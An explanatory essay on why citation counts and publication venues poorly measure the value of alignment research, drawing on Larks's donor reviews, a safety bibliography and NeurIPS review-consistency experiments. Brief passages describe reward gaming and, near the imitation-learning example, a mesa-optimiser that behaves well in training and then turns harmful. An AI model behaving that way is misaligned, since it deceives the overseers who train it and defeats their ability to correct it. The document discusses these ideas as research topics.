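# Citations and publication venues as weak proxies for the quality of alignment research

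## What citations and venues measure, and what a donor wants to know

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety and relies heavily on private donations. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment work, so most organisations turn to donors. One donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's main funder), has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

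A donor choosing between alignment research groups wants to know how much each group's research lowers the risk from AI. Nobody can measure that directly. Citation counts and publication venues are easy to look up, so a donor might use them as proxies, or easy measurements that stand in for a hard one. Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021, judged them by reading their papers and mostly didn't use citations or venues. The argument that these are weak proxies for the quality of alignment research draws on Larks's example.

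A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references. A venue is the journal, conference, preprint server or forum where a work appears. In machine learning the prestigious venues are mostly conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They select papers through peer review, in which other researchers assess each submission. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review.

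Researchers post some alignment work only on arXiv, on the discussion forum LessWrong, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot whose members must first earn the trust of existing ones. One reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they skip the traditional venues. They said that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are busy and nobody wants to publish there. So a paper may be absent from NeurIPS only because its authors never submitted it.

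### Four questions about a paper

"Is this a good alignment paper?" combines four questions. Is the paper sound, meaning that its proofs hold and its experiments support its claims? Is it new? Is it relevant, meaning that the result, if correct, would help with alignment? And how replaceable is it, meaning how likely were researchers not motivated by safety to produce the same work anyway?

A paper can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A proof can be flawless and original but address a problem that no alignment researcher has. A paper on making chatbots follow instructions more reliably can be sound, new and relevant, but a donor who paid for it may still have changed very little, because a company that sells chatbots had good reason to do the same work a few months later.

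Conferences ask their reviewers about soundness and novelty. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines list quality (which covers soundness), clarity, significance, and originality (which covers novelty, including new insight into existing methods). Significance is the closest of these to relevance, but reviewers judge it for the conference's own audience, by whether the results are "impactful for the community" and whether other researchers or practitioners are likely to build on them. ICLR likewise asks reviewers to consider whether a paper brings "sufficient value to the community". For papers that report negative results, NeurIPS states that a result about "something few people would need or want is not significant".

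NeurIPS has a category for "use-inspired" work, in which reviewers check that a paper serves a real need from outside the conference's community. An alignment paper about today's systems might do well there, but one about systems that do not exist yet probably would not, because under the guidelines, papers should address needs that users already have.

Neither conference asks about replaceability. If anything, the significance criterion favors more replaceable work, because the more people want a result, the more people might have produced it.

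Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, reviewed the literature and concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations. They found no evidence that citations reflect soundness, originality or value to society. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) similarly divides research quality into rigour, originality and significance, and allows that citations might indicate the scholarly part of significance. An alignment donor's difficulty is that citations reflect relevance to whoever cites the paper. Citation counts also can't show whether a paper was replaceable, because they record only what happened after it existed, not what would have happened without it.

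### An invented example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that paper A has 1,000 citations, 2 percent of them from alignment papers, and paper B has 60, half of them from alignment papers. A leads by almost 17 to 1 in total citations, but B leads by 30 to 20 in citations from alignment papers. A donor would therefore pick A when ranking by total citations and B when ranking by use within alignment research. A may still be a good paper that hundreds of readers in image recognition find useful.

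The restricted count, 30 against 20, is closer to what the donor wants. It is still easy to misread.

Age is the simplest problem. If A came out one year ago and B three years ago, alignment researchers are citing A 20 times a year and B 10. A donor who decides in December about papers from the same year has almost no citations to go on. Dividing by age helps somewhat, but early citations may mean something different from late ones. *Citations* (2016), subtitled "The Impact Fallacy", treats short-term citations as a currency at the research front, where claims are often transitory, and long-term citations as a sign that a claim has become part of a field's shared knowledge. Older papers also have a head start that compounds. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) describes this as cumulative advantage, in which the chance that an author cites a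 given paper grows in proportion to the citations it already has.

Surveys, which summarise other people's results, also distort citation counts. If B is a survey, many of its 30 citations may be due to its convenience as a single reference for a whole topic. A survey that lists two hundred alignment papers also adds one citation to each of them, whether or not the paper mattered to anyone.

Some citations are criticism. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviewed 41 studies of how and why authors cite, and the share of critical citations varies widely among them. In one study of passages citing a single well-known paper, 3.4 percent were critical. In another, which covered 40 engineering papers, the figure was about 30 percent, but a program had classified the citations by cue phrases such as "however" and "limited to", and only about 60 percent of the passages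 it labelled as criticism were. If ten later papers each show that a proposed alignment scheme fails, the paper proposing it gains ten citations. Those ten papers may well have helped the field, but a donor reading the total would take them for endorsements.

Citations that had little influence on the citing author probably distort citation counts more than hostile citations do. Bornmann and Leibel quote a survey in which 9,380 authors from 15 fields described their own citations, and 54 percent of the citations had had little or no influence on the person making them. Some of the studies that Tahamtan and Bornmann collected used a stricter test and found that only 10 to 15 percent of citing papers used or extended the earlier work in a meaningful way. If the 54 percent figure held for the invented papers, only about 14 of B's 30 citations and 9 of A's 20 would have had more than a little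 influence.

Finally, small groups may cite one another. Suppose that B's authors and their close colleagues wrote 18 of the 30 alignment papers that cite it. Without those, B has 12 citations to A's 20, and the order flips again, though A's count would need the same adjustment. Indirect evidence gives some reason to worry about this in AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists. However, they counted co-authors, not citations, and the figure for AI ethics researchers was nearly as high, at 68.2 percent.

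Even without these distortions, 30 against 20 is a small gap. If citations arrived independently and at random, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about 7 (√(30 + 20)), so a lead of 10 could easily be luck. The restricted counts come closer than the totals of 1,000 and 60 to measuring what the donor wants to know, but they are much noisier.

### The general case against journal metrics, and what alignment adds

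Scientists in other fields have long made a similar complaint about journals. In December 2012, a group of editors and publishers met during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology and developed what became the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA). Their main target was the Journal Impact Factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. It began as a tool to help librarians choose which journals to buy.

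The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment lists the Journal Impact Factor's defects as a measure of research. A few heavily cited articles can raise a journal's average well above what most of its articles receive. The figure also varies by field and combines research papers with reviews. Editors can manipulate it, and the data behind it are not open. The declaration therefore recommends against using journal metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles". It asks funders to tell applicants that a paper's scientific content matters much more than its metrics or the name of the journal, and to give weight to datasets, software and influence on policy and practice.

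DORA supports the case against venues more fully than the case against citations. It encourages researchers to present a range of metrics for individual articles, which would normally include citation counts.

Alignment adds a difficulty that DORA does not address. A funder of cell biology can ask other cell biologists to judge a paper's content, and they will mostly want what the funder wants. But most people who review or cite an alignment paper at a general machine learning conference work on some other problem. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.5 percent of those accepted in 2020 and 6.4 percent in 2025. Their category also includes interpretability and protection against misuse, so the share for alignment alone is smaller. If a conference drew three reviewers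 at random from a pool with 6.4 percent safety researchers, about 82 percent of papers would get no safety researcher. The real odds are better because conferences try to match papers to reviewers by subject, but nobody matches papers to the people who cite them.

*The state of global AI safety research*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research, but that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. As a rough calculation, two of every 100 AI articles are about safety, and together they receive 66 citations. If those two cite AI work at the average rate, they make only 32 citations. So even if safety researchers cited only each other, about half of the citations to their work would have to come from outside the field. A high citation count for a safety paper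 is therefore largely evidence that people outside safety found it useful.

There is a suggestive parallel outside AI. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) compares citation rates with two scores that ChatGPT gave to research, one for general quality and one for value to Mauritius. Citation rates had a weak to moderate positive correlation with the quality score, but their correlation with the Mauritius score was mostly weak and negative. This is weak evidence, because the scores came from a chatbot and not from people in Mauritius. Still, an alignment donor is in a similar position to the Mauritian government, with a specific need that the wider research community does not share.

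### The defence of proxies

Looking up a citation count takes a minute, while reading a technical paper properly takes hours and training that few donors have. Citation counts and publication venues are also public, so anyone can check them. A single evaluator with strong opinions about which research agenda is promising will find it much harder to skew a number that depends on hundreds of other people's decisions than a private judgment.

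Aaen-Stockdale (2019) argues in *Citation counting adds up* that citations demonstrate impact, whereas publication in a highly ranked journal only offers the potential for it. In *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared field-adjusted citation counts with quality assessments for 87,739 journal articles in the UK's national research evaluation. The correlation was positive in every academic field and ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Squaring those figures shows that citations account for roughly 1 to 25 percent of the variation in quality. Thelwall and colleagues also found no number of citations above which every article was excellent.

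The theoretical argument for counting citations is the wisdom of crowds, the idea that individual errors cancel when enough people judge independently. Bornmann and Leibel illustrate it with Francis Galton's report that 787 people guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock show, and their median guess was within 1 percent of the truth. They also quote an older argument by the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan, that citation analysis is shaky for one researcher but often a strong indicator for a whole group's output over a longer period. This ought to appeal to donors, who mostly fund organisations rather than single papers.

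But pooling only removes errors that point in different directions. As Bornmann and Leibel note, researchers can see each other's citations and follow them, so some errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Pooling doesn't solve the alignment donor's main problem either. If most of the people citing an organisation's papers work on something other than alignment, pooling ten years of its papers only gives a steadier estimate of how useful the organisation has been to those people.

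The worry about a biased evaluator is harder to dismiss. Transformer describes alignment funders and researchers who live in the same few cities and are often friends, housemates or partners. A donor from that circle who reads the papers personally may share the authors' blind spots. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, tend to "reinvent" existing methods. An outside reviewer is well placed to catch this. The Transformer article also quotes a warning that papers on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors who may over-interpret what they see.

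Outside review seems most useful for judging soundness and novelty, where a sympathetic insider is most likely to make mistakes, and much less useful for judging relevance and replaceability. A donor could reasonably treat acceptance at a good conference as some evidence of soundness and novelty, and read the paper to judge the other two. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully the reviewers read. Reviewing in computer science is hard, obligatory and unpaid, and according to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT, often enough that ICML has added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice.

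## Larks's yearly reviews, 2016 to 2021

Larks published the first review in December 2016, when a handful of charities were working on the risk from AI. As far as Larks knew, nobody had compared them. Larks wanted to do for these charities roughly what the evaluator GiveWell does for global health charities, and likened the job to a securities analyst's.

Larks admitted that AI risk has no "standardised metric" comparable to the years of life saved that GiveWell can count or the profits an analyst can count, and warned readers to expect a lot of judgement. The case against citations and venues is mostly implicit in the reviews, and readers have to piece it together from how Larks worked and from remarks scattered over six years.

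### From a year's papers to a donation

Each review covered roughly December to the following November. To find papers, Larks searched the websites of organisations and authors, read a newsletter on alignment research, and asked the organisations what else to look at. Larks also used citations to find papers, but not to score them. Larks checked the reference lists of recent papers and used Google Scholar to find works that cited important ones.

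Larks then read the papers and asked what each one contributed, such as new insight into strategy or progress on how an AI should act when it is unsure what is right, and how replaceable it was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that did abstract mathematics about reasoning agents, scored very well on replaceability because Larks thought almost nobody else would have done its work. Research on the safety of self-driving cars scored badly because car companies have strong reasons to do it themselves.

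Most papers had authors from several organisations, so Larks had to divide the credit. Except in fields that list authors alphabetically, Larks assumed that the first author had done most of the work and that contributions dropped off sharply after that. If an author belonged to both a safety organisation and a university, the safety organisation got the credit. In 2016 MIRI got only partial credit for a paper on agents that reason about one another, because the lead author, Jan Leike, had been at the Australian National University. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Larks called arguably the best paper of the year, came mainly from researchers at Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, so it did not count in favour of any charity that a donor might have funded.

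Larks also compared output with budget. In 2016 MIRI spent about $1.75 million and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, about $1.4 million. Larks's list of the year's five most valuable papers included two from MIRI, the one for which MIRI got partial credit, and one that FHI had written with Google DeepMind. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful but thought MIRI's was harder to replace, and decided to give to both, with somewhat more to MIRI. In 2017 Larks made a significant donation to the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, partly because it had spent about $117,000, which Larks found shockingly little for what it produced. Larks conceded in both 2017 and 2018 having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and published the donation decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

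### Weak papers and the citations of *Concrete Problems*

By 2018 AI safety had more money and respect than before, and Larks thought this had attracted a considerable amount of poor work. Larks wrote that many papers amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and that conventional peer review seemed "extremely bad at dealing with this issue".

This is the most direct criticism of peer review in Larks's reviews, and it is hard to check. Larks didn't name the weak papers, reluctant to break what Larks called a "non-aggression convention" among researchers, and didn't say how many had passed peer review. The criticism is an impression rather than a measurement, though it has some value because Larks had read a great deal of the literature.

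Larks added that low-quality contributions might raise the citation count of *Concrete Problems* while using up scarce funding. *Concrete Problems* set out research questions for mainstream machine learning researchers, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to let it explore safely. Anyone who proposes an answer, good or bad, is likely to cite the paper.

In 2017 Larks had welcomed about 95 papers that took up questions from *Concrete Problems*. But Larks did not want to give too much credit for work that made present systems safer without addressing the big problems, because Larks thought such work probably sped up the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. If that is right, some of the papers that raise the citation count of *Concrete Problems* did net harm. This does not make *Concrete Problems* a bad paper, and Larks had praised it before it had most of those citations.

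Larks made better use of another paper's citations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, introduced a set of small simulated environments for testing whether a learning algorithm behaves safely. Larks thought it excellent but noted that only one of the papers that cited it in the following year had used the environments. A forum post that Larks admired had also used them. The number of people who run a set of tests is much more informative than the number who mention it, and Larks had to look at the citing papers to find out how many had run these.

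### Three papers

*Logical Induction* (2016), which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues wrote for MIRI, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where each contract pays $1 if a particular statement is true. If contracts on the ten possible values of a very remote digit of pi cost 30 cents each, a trader could sell one of each for $3, pay out $1 on the correct digit, and keep $2 at no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader using an efficient algorithm could make unlimited profits from the market while risking only a limited sum. The market can still misprice contracts for a while, but not in a way that such a trader could exploit forever. They gave an algorithm that meets this requirement and showed that many other desirable properties follow from the requirement.

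Larks called *Logical Induction* very impressive in December 2016, about three months after MIRI announced it, when its citation count would have been almost useless to a donor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because, by Larks's account, one reviewer was impressed with the paper. So a major funder also seems to have relied on an expert's reading, although that is a large grant to base on one person's opinion.

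Two favourable readings are decent evidence that the mathematics is good, but weaker evidence that it helps with alignment. Larks thought it quite likely that general AI would arrive by a path that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for example by simply adding enough layers to a neural network. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks.

In 2017 MIRI put out a paper that Larks described as basically an easier version of *Logical Induction*. A publication count would have included both papers, but Larks had read the second and gave it little weight, so MIRI didn't get credit twice for one result.

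*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, defends functional decision theory. In the puzzle behind its title, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think he should flee to Aleppo, and if he decides to flee, he has reason to think he should stay. Under functional decision theory, an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. The man then sees that Death will find him in either city, so he stays in Damascus and avoids the journey.

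In 2017 Larks found little new in the paper. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, had accepted it by the time of the 2019 review, and MIRI suggested that Larks mention this as a sign of engagement with mainstream philosophers. A donor who judged the paper by its venue would have rated it much more highly than Larks did.

Larks and the journal may both have been right. Larks had followed MIRI's decision theory for years on its website and on LessWrong, but most readers of *The Journal of Philosophy* had not, so ideas familiar to Larks could easily have been new to them. The authors may also have improved the paper between 2017 and its acceptance. Larks's judgement is more useful to a donor who wants new ideas about alignment, but someone who shares MIRI's background could easily underrate the value of getting its ideas in front of critics. In 2019 Larks also discussed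 two academic philosophers' critiques of functional decision theory. Larks thought that their criticisms rather missed the mark, but that the philosophers had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were attacking.

The third paper is *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It describes a program that learns to imitate a teacher and queries the teacher when it is uncertain. The program keeps several plausible models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 percent to the teacher braking, and 10, 20 and 30 percent to the teacher accelerating. The program brakes with probability 70 percent, accelerates with probability 10 percent, and queries the teacher with the remaining probability of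 20 percent.

This caution matters for alignment because training, which searches for a system that scores well, sometimes finds one that is itself an optimiser with its own goal. Researchers call this a mesa-optimiser. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who pursue many other things. A mesa-optimiser could behave well throughout training and then turn harmful. If one of the program's models of the teacher did this, and suddenly gave a catastrophic action a probability of 100 percent, the program still wouldn't take that action as long as the set also contained an accurate model that gave it a probability of zero. Larks was not sure that the set would contain an accurate model.

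Larks noted that a post on the Alignment Forum made it quite clear that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, but the paper itself never uses the string "mesa". Larks thought the paper excellent but also called it a good example of the problems of academic research, because the omission made its significance much harder to understand. Larks wondered whether reviewers were the reason for the omission. A conference reviewer or a citing author could wrongly conclude that the paper contributes only to imitation learning, and so could a donor who read the paper carefully but not the forum post.

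### What Larks still wanted from formal publication

When Larks asked MIRI for its top achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to a lot of work posted on its own research forum. Larks found the posts interesting but decided not to review them until MIRI had written them up as papers and put them on arXiv. Larks argued that even someone who gives peer review little weight should want proper papers, because without them outsiders find it extremely hard to evaluate the work and newcomers find it hard to enter the field.

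The decision affected how productive MIRI looked. Larks acknowledged that MIRI seemed to have had something of a down year judged on papers alone, and that anyone who counted the forum posts would find it much more productive. So Larks was also using a proxy, though a fairly undemanding one, since it required a finished paper but not a journal's approval.

Larks also saw some value in prestige. In the 2016 review, Larks called technical papers a credible signal of quality, both to donors and to mainstream machine learning researchers, and suggested that an FHI paper on openness in AI development might benefit from the prestige of a journal. In 2020 Larks reported how FHI ranked by citations in a new bibliographic database of the field. But Larks objected to paywalls, which give the author a little prestige and keep many readers away.

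Prestige is also part of what Larks called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which draws people into the field. Solving some of those problems then draws in more people through "credibility and prestige", and the cycle repeats. On this model, a paper at NeurIPS can help with alignment even if its result doesn't, because a talented student who sees it there might decide the subject is respectable.

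In a response to the 2020 review, Alex Flint, an alignment researcher who had helped check Larks's early drafts, praised Larks for not merely counting papers but called the flywheel "completely wrong". Flint argued that, by default, more researchers and more papers make deep work harder, much as adding code to a program or staff to a company does, because most people find it very hard to ignore noise. In the comments, Flint was glad to help anyone who wanted to work on safety but wary of using prestige to attract people. A commenter replied that noise is less of a problem than the comparison with a company suggests, since someone at MIRI claimed to read almost nobody else's work. Neither argument settles the matter, because Flint's rests on analogies with companies and software and the commenter's rests on one person's habits.

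Flint's other point is more troubling for anyone who evaluates research. Flint thought the most valuable quality at the time was depth, meaning technical work that really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Flint suspected that the papers in the review varied hugely in depth, but had no idea how to tell quickly which ones had it. Even years later, Flint found it fearsomely difficult to say which research from 2012 had turned out to matter. If that is right, Larks could hardly have said reliably which papers would matter when they were only a few months old. Still, this is no reason to go back to citation counts, since Flint thought Larks was right to avoid simple metrics.

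### When a donor can't read the work

In late 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would "remain internal-only" unless it decided to release them. Larks found this very awkward. Some safety research might help others build dangerous AI, and a donor who insists on seeing it gives researchers a reason to publish things they shouldn't. But researchers who publish nothing may have produced nothing, or may be fooling themselves about how exciting their secret work is. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

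So Larks stopped giving to MIRI that year, after donating consistently for many years. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Larks had given the secret work little credit and saw no reason to change that opinion much. The caution looks right in this case, although Larks would have given a brilliant secret programme just as little credit.

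Public work can be nearly as hard to judge. Larks didn't really follow the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a forerunner of *Logical Induction*, and wrote that a related paper by Vadim Kosoy seemed impressive but that "I didn't really understand it". In general Larks did not check every proof, though a competent peer reviewer could have, and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. In the 2021 review, Larks considered technical papers much more valuable than papers in ordinary prose, but noted that non-experts can evaluate the prose much more easily.

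Good readers also disagree. Several times Larks had met people whose judgement Larks respected but who admired work Larks considered rubbish. At other times such people argued persuasively that work Larks had admired was very bad, and Larks had learned of their opinions only by chance. This suggests that a single reader's verdict is a noisy measure too. A donor would do better with independent written opinions from several readers, but for most of these years Larks knew of nobody else attempting such a comparison.

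Readers also had to trust Larks. In 2018 Larks disclosed friendships with people at many of the organisations, but no financial ties other than donations. By 2021 Larks had many conflicts of interest and, because of another ethical obligation, could not say which organisations they involved. Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. One commenter suggested labelling the conflict with each organisation as mild or serious, but Larks replied that even revealing that a particular conflict existed would be difficult. Anyone could still read the papers and compare their opinions with Larks's, but few donors had the time.

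That year Larks also asked each organisation, for the first time, which other one it would be most excited to see funded, in order to draw on what researchers knew about each other's plans and abilities. Larks warned that the answers might favour well-known and socially central organisations, and some organisations declined to answer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects, was named far more often than any other. Some of those who named the fund may have hoped for its money, but Larks thought that each could expect only a small share of any extra donation and that most of the answers were honest.

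Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year. Larks described the fund's public disclosures as having been poor and relied partly on information the fund had shared privately. Many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them.

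## Counting citations and testing peer review

Larks mostly ignored citation counts, but donors could soon look them up for the whole field. In December 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They built it as a side project, partly to help donors assess organisations by their output. Larks took FHI's citation ranking from the database.

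### What the database counted

Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it addressed the problem of making transformative AI turn out well and was written for that reason. It did not have to mention transformative AI or to have passed peer review. Their quality threshold was very low, and anything on arXiv would meet it. But they excluded papers that someone would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI, so they applied a rough test of replaceability before counting citations. They generally left out work on self-driving cars and kept work on the foundations of decision theory.

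The core of the database was about 360 papers, books and reports produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, including MIRI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel aimed to list nearly everything these organisations had produced in conventional formats. About 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and papers from elsewhere, were a much less complete sample.

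Riedel and Deibel took citation counts from Google Scholar, listed the most cited papers of each year, and compared the organisations by total papers and total citations. When several organisations had supported a paper, each got an equal share of the credit. Riedel and Deibel knew the real contributions were probably unequal, but working them out would have taken too long.

Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They wrote that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and compared this to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones. They also found that the top of the rankings depended heavily on what counted as TAI safety. Borderline papers, for example on self-driving cars or on interpreting present-day neural networks, have wider audiences and "can dominate the citation counts". They suggested starting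 at the top of the list and skipping any paper not sufficiently devoted to TAI safety. But judging relevance is the hard part, and a donor who can do that doesn't need much help from the ranking.

Totals also depended on which formats were counted, so a donor could have concluded from the same database that the field was shrinking or that it was growing. The safety organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third, which Riedel and Deibel could not explain. Technical papers from all organisations fell less, from 92 to 82. With blog posts and other web content included, the count rose from 125 to 161. That rise may not be real, because Riedel and Deibel had collected posts haphazardly and a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper. The fall in papers may not be real either, because organisations are often slow to hear about their own researchers'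 latest papers.

Dates caused further trouble because Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. So *Cheating Death in Damascus*, public since at least 2017, became a 2020 paper. Apart from blog posts, all of MIRI's 2020 items in the database were preprints from several years earlier that had since reached a journal or conference. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, so its total for 2020 measured work it had done years before.

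### The argument with Jacob Steinhardt

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, welcomed the database but objected to its omissions. Riedel and Deibel had included *AugMix*, a paper on training image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar images, but not a paper that tests classifiers on images with common defects such as blur. Both papers had Dan Hendrycks as first author and were from the same year. The omitted one had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind. He worried that this bias most hurt junior PhD students, and said that Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would be at or near the top in most years if the list included all their safety-relevant work. He acknowledged his own bias, since he had worked with Raghunathan.

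Riedel agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, since asking them for their papers was one of the two main ways to find any. But Riedel now thought that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and would probably leave them out. They weren't bad papers, but Riedel thought that someone would have written them even if nobody were trying to make transformative AI (TAI) safe, and put relevance to TAI safety ahead of recognising great work. Riedel still added the papers Steinhardt had named, but guessed that they would be removed the following year.

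Steinhardt replied that the same rule would remove about half of DeepMind's papers, many of which were on almost identical topics. Riedel was willing to drop most of those too. Steinhardt conceded that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to expect work to be harder to replace than that. He added that judging papers by their motivation could favour well-known safety organisations, because an evaluator may infer the motivation from the organisation's brand.

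Steinhardt's best argument was about verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as required, for example that no small change to an image will change the network's answer. He expected that if a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and academics had ignored them, their papers would reliably have got into the database. In reality, verification had become a popular academic subject, which he attributed to two early papers, one by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter and one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, that had shown other researchers promising approaches. It seemed perverse to prefer papers because nobody had built on them.

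Replaceability is hard to judge because a paper that draws many people into a subject makes it look crowded, and a newcomer may conclude that one of those people would have written the paper anyway. On the other hand, two separate groups had found promising approaches to verification early on, which suggests that the subject was ready for progress and that a third group might soon have found one too.

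Riedel answered that the imaginary MIRI papers should not have been included either. An ideal database would include notable early work, but Riedel had looked at the abstracts of the two verification papers and wrote, "I, as a layman, am unable to tell that they are quite notable". The alternatives were to ask experts or to check whether TAI safety papers had cited each paper, since a bare citation count would not be enough. Steinhardt suggested following citation trails and checking authors' web pages. Riedel and Deibel had tried both and found too few new papers per hour, and Riedel said choosing the right trail took technical expertise that neither of them had.

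Steinhardt's citation figures helped find a gap in the list, but they could not show whether the missing paper belonged there, because anyone who works on image classifiers might cite it. Steinhardt defended the verification papers by describing how other researchers had later used them, which takes knowledge of the field. Riedel partly relied on another proxy, the stated aims of authors and their organisations, and admitted that a MIRI paper that spelled out its connection to safety might make a non-expert think the connection was stronger than it was.

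The exchange also weakens the case for telling donors to read the papers. Riedel had read only abstracts, so this is not a full test of that advice. But few donors know the literature as well as someone who has just sorted more than 1,500 papers, and Riedel still could not pick out two that an expert considered important. When a commenter asked about tools for collecting references, Riedel replied that software already fetched a paper's details in a few clicks, and that the laborious parts were dealing with authors and classifying papers.

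### Two committees for the same paper

The database could not test Larks's complaint that peer review was bad at dealing with weak alignment papers. Two experiments at NeurIPS tested the more basic question of whether two sets of reviewers reach the same decision about the same paper.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two independent committees review each one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee was reviewing the same paper.

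| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, includes 118 withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If different reviewers had judged the same NeurIPS submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. The 2014 figure is uncertain because that experiment included so few papers, but the 2021 experiment had almost the same result.

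Acceptance still carries some information. In 2021 a paper accepted by one committee had a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that one committee had rejected. Selection for a talk or "spotlight", which NeurIPS gives to a few accepted papers, added little. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these but agreed on only three. The other committee rejected 26 of those 54 selections, or 48 percent, about the same rate as for accepted papers in general. A donor should therefore not be much more impressed by a spotlight than by an ordinary acceptance, although 54 is a small sample.

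Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions, and in 48 percent of the answers, they said the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. These are problems of soundness and novelty, which a donor has most reason to rely on peer review to check.

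The 2021 experiment was also flawed, because for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. This could have made the two committees disagree more often, but the effect was probably small, since only two of those papers were accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at why reviewers disagree. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the opinion shared by all the paper's reviewers, how generous or harsh the reviewer generally is, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

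Cortes and Lawrence called the shared part objective quality, but reviewers can also share a mistake. They pointed out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would be consistent without being correct. *APRES* (2026) reports that review committees of language models are more consistent than human ones, but models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes. A reviewer who consistently undervalues alignment work on systems that don't exist yet could do more damage than an erratic one, who would at least let some of it through.

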